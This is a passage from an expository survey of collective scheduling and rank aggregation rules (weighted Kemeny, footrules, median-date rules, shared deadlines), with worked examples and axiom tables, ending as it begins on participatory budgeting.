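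Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, use a stricter version. If the two groups have any best rankings in common, the rule must return exactly those for the combined group. Rules that minimize a sum also satisfy this, since a schedule that is worse for one group and no better for the other has a larger total.

The maximum-tardiness rule satisfies only the weaker version. For the ballots 1,3,2 and 2,1,3, it ties 2,3,1 with 3,2,1, because the worse-off voter has six days of tardiness in both schedules. A third voter, who submits 2,3,1, would get exactly that schedule if voting alone. When all three vote together, the largest tardiness is still six days in both schedules, so the third ballot does not break the tie.

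Length-weighted Copeland and iterative length-weighted minimax violate even the weaker version. Four tasks of equal length and two groups of voters show this:

| Ballot | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| *abcd* | 0 | 3 |
| *bacd* | 6 | 2 |
| *acdb* | 5 | 0 |
| *dbac* | 3 | 0 |
| *adbc* | 2 | 0 |

In the first group of 16 voters, each task needs eight votes to beat another. Task *a* loses only to *b* and is one vote short. Task *b* loses only to *d* and is two votes short. Tasks *c* and *d* have larger shortfalls, so minimax puts *a* first. Among the remaining three, *b* has the smallest shortfall, so it comes second, and *c* beats *d*, so the ranking is *abcd*. The second group also gets *abcd*, which is its majority ranking.

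Together, the 21 voters prefer *b* to *a* by 11 votes to 10, *b* to *d* by 11 to 10, and *b* to *c* by 16 to 5. Task *b* therefore beats every other task, and minimax returns *bacd*. This happens because minimax depends only on each task's worst defeat. Task *b*'s worst defeat was against *d* in the first group and against *a* in the second, and the combined vote reverses both.

Copeland fails on the same ballots. In the first group it ties *a* with *b* and *c* with *d*, so *abcd* is one of its four results. In the second group *abcd* is its only result, but for the combined group it returns only *bacd*. Plain Kemeny returns *bacd* for the first group, so the two groups have no common result and the conflict does not arise.

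The first group also shows that both methods violate local independence. Deleting *d*, the last task in *abcd*, leaves *b* unbeaten and moves it ahead of *a*.

| Rule | Independence | Local independence | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length-weighted Kemeny | no | yes | yes |
| Total tardiness | no | no | yes |
| Total deviation | no | no | yes |
| Total lateness | yes | yes | yes |
| Length-based Borda | no | no | yes |
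| Length-weighted Copeland | no | no | no |
| Iterative length-weighted minimax | no | no | no |

The middle column uses the usual definition, which closes the gaps in the ballots.

Durand and Pascual point out that earlier rules for collective schedules satisfied either reinforcement or the length-weighted Condorcet principle, but not both. Length-weighted Kemeny satisfies both because its total penalty is a sum over voters and over pairs of items. The sum over voters gives reinforcement, and the sum over pairs, with the right penalty for each pair, gives the Condorcet principle and local independence. Total tardiness is also a sum over voters, but a voter's tardiness is not a sum over pairs.

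### The characterisation of Kemeny

Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny is the only rule for rankings that satisfies neutrality, their strict version of reinforcement and a Condorcet condition. That condition concerns neighbours in the outcome:

- If a majority prefers *a* to *b*, the rule never returns a ranking with *b* immediately before *a*.
- If the vote between *a* and *b* is tied and the rule returns a ranking in which they are neighbours, it also returns the ranking with the two exchanged.

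The first part implies ordinary Condorcet consistency, because any ranking other than the majority ranking has at least one pair of neighbours in the wrong order. The second part rules out extra tie-breaks. Without it, a rule could break ties among the best Kemeny rankings by their footrule totals and still satisfy the other conditions.

Pascual and colleagues inferred from this theorem, rather than from an example, that their versions of Copeland and minimax violate reinforcement. When all lengths are equal, both methods are neutral and satisfy ordinary Condorcet consistency, so if they also satisfied reinforcement, they would have to agree with Kemeny.

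The theorem requires the outcome to be a full ranking. Young and Levenglick also proved that with three or more items, no rule that returns only winners can satisfy both reinforcement and the Condorcet condition. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) shows that five voters are enough for this conflict if the rule is also anonymous and neutral.

An example with three equally long tasks shows how rankings avoid it. Two voters submit *cab* and one submits *acb*, so Kemeny returns *cab* for this group. In a second group, two voters submit each of *acb*, *cba* and *bac*. These votes form a cycle, so Kemeny returns all three rankings as tied. For all nine voters together, it returns *acb*. If only the first task counted, this would violate reinforcement, because *c* comes first in the first group's result and in one of the second group's tied results, but *a* comes first in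 the combined result. Reinforcement for full rankings doesn't apply here, because the two groups' results have no ranking in common.

*The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (Lederer, Peters and Wąs, 2024) keeps neutrality and reinforcement, adds a mild continuity condition, and replaces the Condorcet condition with a requirement of proportional influence when the profile contains only two different rankings. The only rule that satisfies all four conditions minimises the sum of squared swap distances. In the paper's hotel example, a ranking by price and a ranking by user score disagree on ten pairs. If price has 70% of the weight, the result agrees with the price ranking on seven of those pairs and with the score ranking on three, whereas the Kemeny rule would return the price ranking.

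Length-weighted Kemeny can also give a minority some influence, depending on the lengths. A bloc with 30% of the votes wins a disputed pair if its preferred task is less than three-sevenths as long as the other, unless a cycle changes the result. If all tasks are equally long, the bloc wins no such pairs.

### Without neutrality

Length-weighted Kemeny cannot be characterised in a similar way, as the only neutral rule with reinforcement and the length-weighted Condorcet principle, because no neutral rule can follow that principle. Durand and Pascual, who raise the question, do not prove a replacement theorem, and Durand's 2026 paper adds results on computing time but no characterisation.

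Neutrality can be weakened to apply only between tasks of equal length. If all tasks are equally long, Young and Levenglick's theorem still implies that the rule must be Kemeny, but when lengths differ, more than one rule qualifies. For example, we can multiply length-weighted Kemeny's penalties for each pair by any positive number that depends only on the two lengths. Both orders of the pair get the same factor, so the thresholds stay the same. The total is still a sum over voters and pairs, so the new rule still satisfies reinforcement, local independence and the length-weighted Condorcet principle.

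For example, we can divide each pair's penalties by the combined length of the two tasks. Take the earlier cycle with lengths 1, 10 and 2 for *a*, *b* and *c*, where 50 voters submit *cba* and 50 submit *bac*. These are the costs of three schedules:

| Schedule | Length-weighted Kemeny | Divided by combined length |
|---|---|---|
| *acb* | 250 | **34.1** |
| *cba* | **200** | 41.7 |
| *bac* | 550 | 58.3 |

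Under each rule, the other three schedules score worse than the best one. Length-weighted Kemeny still returns *cba*, but the new rule returns *acb*, which puts *a* before *b* even though every voter prefers *b* before *a*.

A uniqueness theorem would therefore need another axiom to settle how to weigh a disagreement about one pair against a disagreement about another pair with different lengths. Length-weighted Kemeny measures disagreements in voter-days of delay, and the rule in the right-hand column measures them in missing votes. The axioms above allow both rules because they fix the threshold for each pair but not the relative weight of different pairs.

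## Weights that express importance instead of duration

An item's length is the time it takes up in a schedule, while an importance weight only makes mistakes about the item more serious. Every web page takes up one line in a list of search results, but misplacing a highly relevant page does more harm than misplacing an irrelevant one. The harm also depends on where the mistake is, because people look at the first few results much more than at the rest.

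*Generalized Distances between Rankings* (Kumar and Vassilvitskii, 2010) distinguishes item weights from position weights. An *item weight* stays with a page wherever it is ranked, while a *position weight* applies to a place in the list, whichever page fills it. The two kinds of weight affect the axioms in almost opposite ways.

### Kemeny with item weights

The importance-weighted Kemeny rule multiplies the weights of any two items that the collective ranking and a ballot put in opposite orders:

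K_w(R, V) = sum, over all pairs x, y that R and V put in opposite orders, of w(x) × w(y)

The rule returns the ranking with the smallest total over all ballots. Kumar and Vassilvitskii credit Shieh and colleagues with an earlier version that also used products. According to *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014), Shieh wanted to evaluate structural engineering software by comparing two rankings of the same variables, giving more weight to the important ones.

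The product of two items' weights can be read as a count of pairs. If an item of weight 3 becomes three copies of weight 1 that stay together on every ballot, and an item of weight 2 becomes two such copies, then reversing the two items reverses six pairs of copies. Kumar and Vassilvitskii use this to show that the weighted distance equals the ordinary swap distance between the two longer rankings of copies.

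With importance weights, the penalty for misordering two items is the same whichever one is wrongly placed first. If the weights are 9 and 1, either mistake has a penalty of 9. Length-weighted Kemeny instead penalizes delay, so wrongly putting a nine-day task before a one-day task has a penalty of 9, while the opposite mistake has a penalty of 1.

### Why unanimous orders survive

Length-weighted Kemeny can reverse an order that every voter agrees on, but importance-weighted Kemeny cannot. Kumar and Vassilvitskii do not discuss unanimity, so the proof below is not from their paper.

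Suppose all *v* voters place *a* before *b*, but the outcome runs *b*, then some other items, then *a*. Let N(x, y) be the number of voters who place x before y. There are two ways to restore the agreed order:

- **Move *b* to just after *a*.** For each item x in between, the cost changes by w(b) × w(x) × (N(b, x) − N(x, b)). Correcting the order of *a* and *b* saves w(a) × w(b) × *v*.
- **Move *a* to just before *b*.** For each item x in between, the cost changes by w(a) × w(x) × (N(x, a) − N(a, x)). The saving on *a* and *b* is the same.

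Divide the first total change by w(b) and the second by w(a), then add the results. Each item x in between contributes w(x) times

(N(b, x) − N(a, x)) + (N(x, a) − N(x, b))

Any voter who places *b* before x also places *a* before x, so the first bracket is never positive. Any voter who places x before *a* also places x before *b*, so the second is never positive either. The savings contribute −*v* × (w(a) + w(b)), which makes the sum negative. At least one of the two moves therefore lowers the total cost, so the original ranking was not optimal.

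The division works because every change caused by moving *b* contains the factor w(*b*). Lengths provide no such factor, because the penalty for ordering *b* and *x* wrongly is the length of whichever item is placed first.

### Majorities, cycles and neutrality

Each voter overruled on a pair adds the product of the two items' weights to the penalty, whichever order wins. The majority's order therefore always has the smaller penalty, and a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair has the smallest total penalty. The rule satisfies ordinary Condorcet consistency, with a threshold of one half for every item. Like length-weighted Kemeny, it also satisfies reinforcement and local independence, because its total penalty is a sum over voters and pairs.

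The weights therefore matter only when majority preferences form a cycle. In the earlier cycle, the ballots are *abc*, *bca* and *cab*, and plain Kemeny ties all three. If *a*, *b* and *c* have weights of 1, 2 and 3, the total weighted distance from the ballots is 14 for *abc*, 13 for *bca* and 17 for *cab*, so the rule returns *bca*. This ranking overrules the majority on *a* and *b*, the pair with the smallest product of weights.

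The same profile shows that the rule is not neutral. If every voter exchanges *a* and *c*, a neutral rule must return *bac*. Importance-weighted Kemeny returns *acb* instead, because overruling the majority on *a* and *b* still adds the least weighted disagreement.

Importance-weighted Kemeny satisfies Young and Levenglick's strict version of reinforcement and their Condorcet condition for neighbouring items. Young and Levenglick proved that only plain Kemeny satisfies both of these and neutrality, so the weighted rule must violate neutrality, though it still treats items of equal weight alike.

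### Adding the weights instead of multiplying them

A symmetric cost can be a sum instead of a product. *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance* (Aveni, Crippa and Principi, 2024) studies a family of distances in which a reversed pair can cost the sum of its two weights. *A Scalable and Unified Framework to Weighted Rank Aggregation* (Carmel, Das and Nguyen, 2026) uses the average, which is half the sum and so leads to the same outcomes. Its algorithm handles rankings too long for one machine to store, and with high probability finds a ranking whose cost is at most about 1.9 times the minimum.

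In *Element weighted Kemeny distance for ranking data*, Albano and Plaia (2021) consider whether a disagreement about the order of two items should be weighted by the average or the product of the items' weights. Their example has three items with weights of 10, 10 and 1. Swapping the two important items gives a distance of 20 with averages and 200 with products. Moving the unimportant item from last place to first gives 22 with averages, slightly more than the swap, but only 40 with products. Albano and Plaia choose products because they think a disagreement about the two important items should count most.

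Unanimity gives a further reason to prefer products. The summed version satisfies reinforcement and the Condorcet principle, as Aveni and colleagues prove, but it can reverse a unanimous order. To construct an example, let *a* have weight 1, *b* weight 10 and *y* weight 90, and let X stand for five more items of weight 1, always in the same order. There are five voters:

| Ballot | Voters |
|---|---|
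| *a, b,* X, *y* | 2 |
| *y, a, b,* X | 2 |
| X, *y, a, b* | 1 |

All five place *a* before *b*. Among the rankings that respect this, *a, b,* X, *y* has the lowest cost, 1,548, but *b,* X, *y, a* has a cost of 1,542.

Four voters want both *a* and *b* before X. Putting *b* behind X adds a penalty of 11 per item, but putting *a* there adds only 2, so *b* stays in front of X while *a* can move to the end, which satisfies the three voters who want the very important item *y* before *a*. With products, both the penalty for putting an item behind X and the reduction from putting it behind *y* are ten times as large for *b* as for *a*. The two items therefore move to the end together, and the rule returns X, *y, a, b*, which keeps the agreed order.

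A symmetric cost for each pair is therefore enough to preserve majority rule, but not to preserve unanimity. The product preserves both.

### Two weighted footrules

The importance-weighted footrule multiplies the number of places that an item moves by the item's weight:

F(R, V) = sum over all items x of w(x) × |position of x in R − position of x in V|

This rule can break unanimity with four items and three voters. Let *a* have weight 1 and *b*, *c* and *d* weight 10, with the ballots *cdab*, *cabd* and *adbc*. Every voter places *a* before *b*. These are the costs of putting each item in each place, added over the three voters:

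| Item | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 3 | 2 | 3 | **6** |
| *b* | 70 | 40 | **10** | 20 |
| *c* | **30** | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| *d* | 50 | **20** | 30 | 40 |

The best ranking is *cdba*, which has a cost of 66. The best ranking with *a* before *b* is *cdab*, which has a cost of 73. Both *a* and *b* fit best in third place or earlier. Third place goes to *b* because moving it there from fourth lowers the cost by 10, while moving *a* from third to fourth raises it by only 3. Reversing all the ballots reverses the best ranking, so the rule can also fail when everyone puts the more important item first.

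Kumar and Vassilvitskii mention this footrule but prefer one that also measures distance in weight. If W(x, R) is the weight of x plus that of everything before it in R, their version is

F_w(R, V) = sum over all items x of w(x) × |W(x, R) − W(x, V)|

The weight now acts as a length as well as an importance. The benefit is that F_w is always at least K_w and at most twice K_w, just as the ordinary footrule is always between one and two times the ordinary swap distance. For example, with weights of 1, 2 and 3, the rankings *abc* and *bca* are 5 apart by K_w and 10 apart by F_w. The simple footrule has no such bounds relative to K_w, since doubling every weight doubles the footrule distance but quadruples K_w.

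The simple footrule is as easy to compute as the ordinary one, but Durand proved that the other version is NP-hard even with four voters.

On the three ballots above, F_w respects the unanimous order, since *cdab* costs 640 and *cdba* costs 660. But it can also violate unanimity. Let *a* and *d* have weight 1, *b* and *e* weight 2, and *c* weight 3. Two voters submit *abcde*, two submit *decab* and one submits *dabce*. All five place *a* before *b*, but the best ranking is *dbcae*, which costs 82, while the best ranking with *a* before *b* costs 84. Four of the voters place items with a total weight of 3 in front of *c*, and moving *c* one unit from that position would add at least 9 to the cost. If *d* comes first, as it does on three ballots, 2 units remain in front of *c*, which *b* fills exactly and *a* does not.

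### Weights on positions

Kemeny derived the swap distance from a set of axioms. One of them requires that if a ranking lies between two others, its distances to those two add up to the distance between the two. Farnoud, Touri and Milenkovic (2012) weaken this axiom in *Novel Distance Measures for Vote Aggregation*, requiring only that at least one ranking between the two has this property. Each swap of neighbours can then have a weight that depends on its place in the list, and the distance between two rankings is the smallest total weight of any series of swaps that turns one into the other.

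Suppose that, with three items, swapping the first two places gives a distance of 2 and swapping the last two gives a distance of 1. Aveni and colleagues interpret such distances by counting *menus*, which are sets of two or more items. The distance between two rankings is the number of menus for which their highest-ranked items differ. For example, *abc* and *bac* have different highest-ranked items for {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *b*, *c*}, while *abc* and *acb* differ only for {*b*, *c*}.

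Position weights preserve neutrality, since exchanging two names changes no distance, but they can violate the Condorcet principle. Suppose four voters submit *abc*, two submit *bac* and three submit *cba*. The majority ranking is *bac*, because *b* beats *a* by five votes to four and both beat *c* by six to three. But *abc* has a smaller total distance than *bac*, 16 compared with 17.

Putting *b* first adds 2 for each of the four *abc* voters and subtracts 2 for each of the two *bac* voters. It subtracts only 1 for each of the three *cba* voters, because they have *a* and *b* at the bottom of their ballots, where a swap counts for less. Aveni and colleagues prove that the principle fails whenever menus of three or more items count. If only the menu of all items counts, the first item in the outcome is the one that the most voters rank first.

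Pairwise unanimity holds in this family as long as no menu has a negative weight and menus of two items have positive weight. The proof starts with an outcome that places *b* before *a* even though every voter places *a* before *b*, and exchanges the two items. Aveni and colleagues prove a related result, that if every voter has the same items in the first *k* places, the outcome does too.

- From a menu with both items, no voter chooses *b*, so choosing *a* instead of *b* cannot lose a match. From {*a*, *b*} itself, it gains a match with every voter.
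- Menus with only one of the items come in pairs, such as {*a*, *c*} and {*b*, *c*}. If the exchange loses a match on one menu in a pair, it gains a match on the other.
- Choices from menus with neither item stay the same.

The total distance therefore falls, so the original outcome was not optimal.

| Rule | Pairwise unanimity | Condorcet consistency | Neutrality | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
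| Kemeny, product of item weights | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Kemeny, sum or average of item weights | no | yes | no | yes |
| Importance-weighted footrule | no | no | no | yes |
| Kumar and Vassilvitskii's footrule | no | no | no | yes |
| Kemeny with position weights, as counted by menus | yes | no | yes | yes |

Kumar and Vassilvitskii handle position weights by giving each item the average swap cost of the places it crosses and treating this average as an item weight. Chen, Li and Feng (2012), in *A New Weighted Spearman's Footrule as A Measure of Distance between Rankings*, found an odd result of this method. With swap costs of 3 and 2, the footrule distance from *abc* is 25 for *bca* but only 17.5 for the complete reversal *cba*. In the reversal, *b* stays in place, so it gets a default weight of 1.

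In *The General Stability of Ranking*, Chen and Jagadish (2026) instead give an item that keeps its position the weight of that position. They use distances weighted this way to test how much a published ranking, such as one of universities, would change if its compilers weighted the criteria differently.

### Importance as urgency

A city that considers a school three times as important as a row of benches may mean that a month's delay to the school is three times as bad. Symmetric weights do not express this. Suppose instead that all tasks take equally long, and that a reversed pair costs the weight of the task that the collective schedule wrongly puts second. By the same calculation as for lengths, *a* then needs this share of the votes to go before *b*:

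w(b) / (w(a) + w(b))

With weights of 9 and 1, the important task needs only 10%.

This rule can break unanimity even when all tasks have the same length. Reversing every ballot and the outcome turns it into length-weighted Kemeny, with the weights as lengths, so the earlier counterexamples also work here once reversed. Let tasks 1, 2 and 3 have weights 20, 5 and 1, and let two voters submit 2,3,1 and 3,1,2. Both place task 3 before task 1, but the rule returns 1,2,3, which has a total penalty of 8, because the best schedule that respects their agreement has a penalty of 10. The one-sided penalty endangers unanimity whether the weights represent duration or importance.

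The product avoids this problem, but it does not give important items priority. If 60 of 100 voters want the benches before the school, the benches go first however large the school's weight is. In a cycle, a large weight helps preserve an item's defeats as well as its victories. In the example with weights 1, 2 and 3, *c* stays ahead of *a* but also behind *b*. Aveni and colleagues suggest item weights for sponsored links, where the search engine's operator has its own preferences. But under any of the symmetric Kemeny rules, giving a link more weight does not necessarily move it up the list.

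## Deadlines and release dates that all voters share

Voters can agree on dates as well as on the order of tasks. If a cycle path serves a school, all voters might schedule it to be finished before the school year starts. They might also all schedule work funded by a grant to start no earlier than April, when the grant arrives. April is a *release date*, the earliest time a task can start.

Pascual and colleagues listed release dates and dependencies between tasks among the extensions left to study. Durand and Pascual study both in *Ordering Collective Unit Tasks*, where every task has length 1. The timetable then consists of equal slots, so a task in the third slot starts at time 2 and finishes at time 3, whichever tasks come before it.

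### Two kinds of ballot and two costs

A voter can submit a preferred order, as in the earlier sections, or an interval for each task. An *interval ballot* gives every task an earliest start *r* and a latest finish *d*. If the collective schedule finishes the task at time C, it starts at C − 1, and there are two ways to measure the voter's dissatisfaction:

- Count: 1 if C − 1 < *r* or C > *d*, and 0 otherwise
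- Distance: max(0, *r* − (C − 1), C − *d*)

Suppose a resident wants a road closed for repairs some time between weeks 2 and 6. If the repairs finish in week 9, the count is 1 and the distance is 3. The count suits work that is useless if it misses its date by any margin, such as the opening of a festival, while the distance suits work that becomes more of a nuisance with each week of delay.

The *count rule* and the *distance rule* add up these costs over all voters and tasks and choose the schedule with the smallest total. To apply them to an order ballot, an organiser can let each task's interval run from time 0 to its completion time on the ballot, so that only lateness matters, or shrink it to the exact slot the voter chose. The distance rule then minimises total tardiness in the first version and total deviation in the second, and both select the same schedules when all lengths are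 equal. The count rule can select different schedules, because the first version counts late tasks and the second counts tasks in the wrong slot.

Minimising the number of late tasks and minimising total tardiness can lead to very different schedules. If one voter submits *abcdef* and another *badcfe*, using either ballot as the schedule makes three tasks late for the other voter, by one slot each. The schedule *bcdefa* makes only *a* late, but for both voters, so it counts as two late tasks. It therefore has fewer late tasks than either ballot. However, *a* is five slots late for one voter and four for the other, so total tardiness is 9, compared with 3 for either ballot.

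### The median-date rule

Putting each task at its median completion time would minimise the total distance if the medians were all different and filled all the slots, but usually several tasks have the same median.

The *median-date rule* sorts the tasks by median completion time, as the shortcut for total deviation does. It has no worst-case guarantee when lengths differ, but when all tasks have length 1, its total tardiness is at most twice the minimum. For each time *t*, the proof counts the pairs of a voter and a task where the voter wants the task finished by *t* but the schedule finishes it later. A task that is three slots late for a voter is counted at three different times, so the counts for all *t* add up to the total tardiness.

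Now fix *t* and suppose there are *v* voters. Compare the rule's first *t* tasks with any other set of *t* tasks, which replaces *k* of them.

- **All of the rule's first *t* tasks have medians of *t* or less.** At least half of the voters want each of them by *t*. Each replacement can therefore remove at most *v*/2 late pairs. But the *k* tasks left out are now late for at least half of the voters, so at least *kv*/2 late pairs remain.
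- **Some of them have later medians.** The rule has then already included every task with a median of *t* or less, so at most half of the voters want any of the new tasks by *t*. Again, each replacement removes at most *v*/2 late pairs. For each new task, at least half of the voters see a slot go to something they want later, which pushes out a task they want by *t*. At least *kv*/2 late pairs remain here too.

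In both cases, the other choice removes at most *kv*/2 late pairs and leaves at least that many, so the rule's count is at most twice the other's. This holds at every time *t*, so it also holds for the totals.

The rule also satisfies pairwise unanimity. If every voter finishes *a* before *b*, the median for *a* is earlier than the median for *b*. Deadlines and release dates that all voters share are harder to respect than a shared order.

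### Three versions of unanimity for dates

Unanimity about dates can take three forms:

- **Exact start:** if every voter starts a task at time X, so does the outcome.
- **Earliest start:** if no voter starts a task before time X, neither does the outcome.
- **Latest finish:** if every voter finishes a task by time X, so does the outcome.

Voters are unlikely to all give a task exactly the same start time unless something explains it. The other two kinds of agreement exist in every profile, because each task has an earliest and a latest place among the ballots. The last two axioms therefore forbid any outcome that puts a task outside the range voters chose for it, even if no real release date or deadline explains that range.

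With order ballots, some schedule always meets all the shared dates, because each ballot is itself such a schedule. With interval ballots, there may be no such schedule. For example, if every voter wants both the library and the pool in the first slot, no schedule can meet both requests. The results below are for order ballots.

**Counting tasks in the wrong slot** always gives a task the exact start time that all voters agree on. Suppose every voter wants *x* in the third slot, but the schedule has *y* there. No voter wants *y* there, so swapping the two tasks puts *x* in the correct slot for every voter without adding any errors for *y*.

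The same rule can break the other two axioms. Suppose six voters submit *xbcad*, *xbcda*, *axcbd*, *axcdb*, *abxcd* and *abxdc*. They all put *x* in the first three slots, with two voters choosing each slot, but four want *a* first, four want *b* second and four want *c* third. The best schedules start with *abc* and match the voters' slots 15 times, whereas a schedule with *x* in the first three slots matches them at most 14 times. Reversing each ballot gives an example for the earliest start.

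For any one shared date, **counting late tasks** gives at least one best schedule that respects it. If *x* finishes after every voter wanted it, swapping it with the task in the earliest slot that any voter chose for *x* makes *x* on time for everyone. At worst, the displaced task becomes late for everyone instead. But that task may have a shared date of its own. In the example with *abcdef* and *badcfe*, both voters have *a* and *b* in the first two slots, *c* and *d* in the next two, and *e* and *f* in the last two. Any schedule that keeps each pair in those slots has three late tasks. The minimum is two, so every best schedule finishes some task later than both voters wanted and starts another earlier than both wanted.

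Under **the distance rule**, too, at least one best schedule respects any one shared date. If a schedule runs *x* three slots too early for every voter, moving it three slots later reduces the distance by three units per voter. The three tasks that *x* passes each move one slot earlier, which adds at most one unit per voter and task, so the total distance does not rise. For exact shared starts, the argument works for all tasks at once, because the tasks that move can jump over any already in the right place.

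For earliest starts and latest finishes, it can be impossible to satisfy everyone's shared dates at the minimum distance. The following example, which is not from Durand and Pascual's paper, has nine tasks and three voters:

| Voter | Ballot |
|---|---|
| First | *x, m, a, b, d, e, c, y, z* |
| Second | *y, m, b, c, d, e, a, z, x* |
| Third | *z, m, c, a, d, e, b, x, y* |

Only *x*, *y* and *z* are ranked first by any voter, and each is first on one ballot and last or second to last on the other two. Starting with any of them gives a total deviation of at least 48. The schedule *a, m, b, c, d, e, x, y, z* has a deviation of 46, as does the same schedule with *a* and *m* swapped. Every best schedule therefore starts with a task that all three voters wanted later. Moving a task forward from the middle adds less deviation than moving one from the end to suit a single voter.

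The median-date rule can break all three axioms with four tasks. Suppose three voters submit *cbxa*, *acxb* and *baxc*. All three ballots finish *x* at time 3, but the other tasks each have a median finishing time of 2, so the rule puts *x* last, at time 4. The distance rule keeps *x* third, with a total tardiness of 6, compared with 7 under the median-date rule. If the voters reverse their ballots, they all put *x* second, but the median-date rule puts it first.

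| Rule | Exact start | Earliest start | Latest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of tasks in the wrong slot | respected | can fail | can fail |
| Count of late tasks | in at least one best schedule | only for one task at a time | only for one task at a time |
| Distance | in at least one best schedule | only for one task at a time | only for one task at a time |
| Median date | can fail | can fail | can fail |

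"Only for one task at a time" means that each shared date holds in some best schedule, but there may be no best schedule in which they all hold.

### Imposing the dates

An organiser who wants to guarantee that a date is met can make it a constraint. When all tasks have length 1, this makes the problem barely any harder, because the assignment method that Dwork, Kumar and colleagues used for the footrule in *Rank Aggregation Methods for the Web* (2001) still works.

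The organiser can impose a release date or a deadline by forbidding the slots before the release date or after the deadline, then running the same algorithm. This works for both costs and both kinds of ballot, even if the ballots violate the dates. If the dates are incompatible, the algorithm finds that no complete assignment exists.

In the nine-task example, imposing every shared date raises the deviation from 46 to 48, and the first voter's ballot is then one of the best schedules. As with pairwise unanimity, the deviation can at most double, because every ballot meets all the shared dates and the best ballot has at most twice the unconstrained minimum deviation.

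These constraints are attractive because their drawback is so small. But dates inferred from the ballots are as unreliable as an inferred order, since one unusual ballot can change them.

### Precedence constraints

A *precedence constraint* requires one task to come before another, as when a city must lay pipes before it resurfaces the street. How it affects the difficulty of the problem depends on whether the ballots satisfy it.

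If every ballot satisfies the constraints, the distance rule remains easy to compute. The organiser first ignores the constraints and finds a best schedule by assigning tasks to slots. The exchanges used for pairwise unanimity then put any misplaced pairs in the right order without increasing the distance. Each exchange also lowers the swap distance to every ballot, so there can be no more exchanges than pairs of tasks. The result is a best schedule that satisfies all the constraints.

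This repair does not work for the count rule. Suppose a voter wants *a* to finish at time 1 and *b* at time 3, and the schedule finishes *b* at time 2 and *a* at time 4. Only *a* is late. After the exchange, *a* finishes at time 2 and *b* at time 4, so both are late. Moving an already late task to the end adds no further penalty, so finishing *a* last can be worthwhile. Durand and Pascual leave open whether another fast method exists for the count rule when all ballots respect the constraints.

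If the ballots violate the constraints, finding the best schedule becomes NP-hard. A deadline only removes some slots for one task, but a precedence constraint links two tasks, since the slots open to the street depend on when the pipes are scheduled. The assignment method cannot represent this link, and exchanges cannot repair the schedule without some loss. If voters want the street early and the pipes late, the organiser must move the pipes earlier, the street later, or do some of both, and each choice affects the slots available to other pairs.

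An organiser who knows the dependencies can avoid the hard case under the distance rule by announcing them before the vote and accepting only ballots that respect them. Every constraint is then unanimous, and the exchanges satisfy it without any loss.

### When the lengths differ

The proof for the distance rule relies on equal lengths, because moving one task past another then shifts the other by just one slot. An example constructed to illustrate unequal lengths uses the same three ballots as before, *cbxa*, *acxb* and *baxc*, but gives *x* length 4 while *a*, *b* and *c* keep length 1. Task *x* now finishes at time 6 on all three ballots.

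| Length of *x* | Place of *x* | Total deviation | Total tardiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | third | **12** | **6** |
| 1 | last | 14 | 7 |
| 4 | third | 24 | 12 |
| 4 | last | **23** | **7** |

When *x* has length 4, both rules put it last, so it finishes at time 7. Every best schedule therefore misses the shared deadline, even though *x* is the only task with an exact shared date. Moving *x* from third place to last makes it one unit late for each of the three voters, which adds 3 to both total deviation and total tardiness. It also lets the task behind *x* finish four units earlier. Two voters wanted that task early, so the change reduces both totals by 8. The third wanted it last, so the change adds 4 to total deviation, which counts earliness, but nothing to total tardiness. Overall, total deviation falls by 1 and total tardiness by 5.

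The same calculation shows that total deviation breaks the deadline whenever *x* is longer than 3, and that total tardiness already breaks it at length 2. Pairwise unanimity fails in a similar way when lengths are unequal, but here the voters agree on a date, not on the order of any two tasks.

When lengths differ, the organiser can still impose the deadline, but the assignment method fails and minimising total deviation is NP-hard. The hardness proof uses tasks that one voter wants at the very beginning and another at the very end, so it does not show that the problem is hard when voters nearly agree on the dates. Durand suggests studying whether the problem gets easier when each task's preferred completion times are close together.

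## Choosing projects under a budget

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which projects to fund within a fixed budget, not on their order. In *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, Rey and Maly (2023) trace the practice to Porto Alegre, Brazil, where it began in 1989, and report that most countries now have some version of it. A city usually collects proposals, estimates their costs and puts a shortlist to the vote. Warsaw's 2023 ballot had 138 projects.

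When there are many projects, voters can't compare all the affordable sets. *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules* (2026) notes that most real processes use approval ballots, on which voters mark the projects they support. Some researchers study ranked ballots instead. In the basic model, the city funds each project in full or not at all.

### Two measures of satisfaction

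An approval ballot doesn't show how much a voter would gain from a set of projects, so a rule has to assume a measure. There are two standard ones:

- Count: the number of funded projects that the voter approves
- Money: the total cost of the funded projects that the voter approves

*A Framework for Approval-based Budgeting Methods* (Faliszewski and Talmon, 2018) includes both the number of approved projects funded and their total cost among its measures of voter satisfaction, and *The Complexity of Justified Representation with Additive Utilities* (2026) defines the same two. Suppose a voter approves a €900,000 cycle path and a €100,000 playground. The two count equally under the first measure, while the path counts nine times as much under the second. Rey and Maly criticise both assumptions, because a very expensive project and a very cheap one rarely give equal satisfaction, but satisfaction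 isn't exactly proportional to cost either.

Baychkov, Brill and Peters (2025), in *Utilitarian Guarantees for the Method of Equal Shares*, treat count and money as the two extremes of a family of ways to value projects. In each of these, a more expensive project is worth at least as much as a cheaper one, but no more per euro. Valuing projects by the square root of their cost lies between the extremes and makes the path worth three playgrounds.

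The simplest rules maximise the total over all voters. If votes(x) is the number of voters who approve project x, they choose the affordable set with the largest value of these sums:

- Most-approvals rule: sum over funded projects x of votes(x)
- Most-money rule: sum over funded projects x of votes(x) × cost(x)

When all projects cost the same, both rules fund the projects with the most votes. When costs differ, the most-approvals rule is still easy to compute, but Faliszewski and Talmon show that the most-money rule is NP-hard.

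### Greedy rules and equal shares

A greedy rule goes through the projects in order of satisfaction per euro and funds each one that still fits the budget. If satisfaction is measured by the number of funded projects a voter approved, projects are ordered by votes divided by cost. If it is measured by the money spent on those projects, the cost cancels out and they are ordered by votes alone. Rey and Maly report that cities use this second version most.

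The vote-order rule can ignore large minorities. If 60% of voters approve only infrastructure and 40% approve only leisure projects, infrastructure can take the whole budget. The *method of equal shares*, which Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron (2020), in *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities*, study under the name Rule X, avoids this by giving each voter control of an equal part of the budget:

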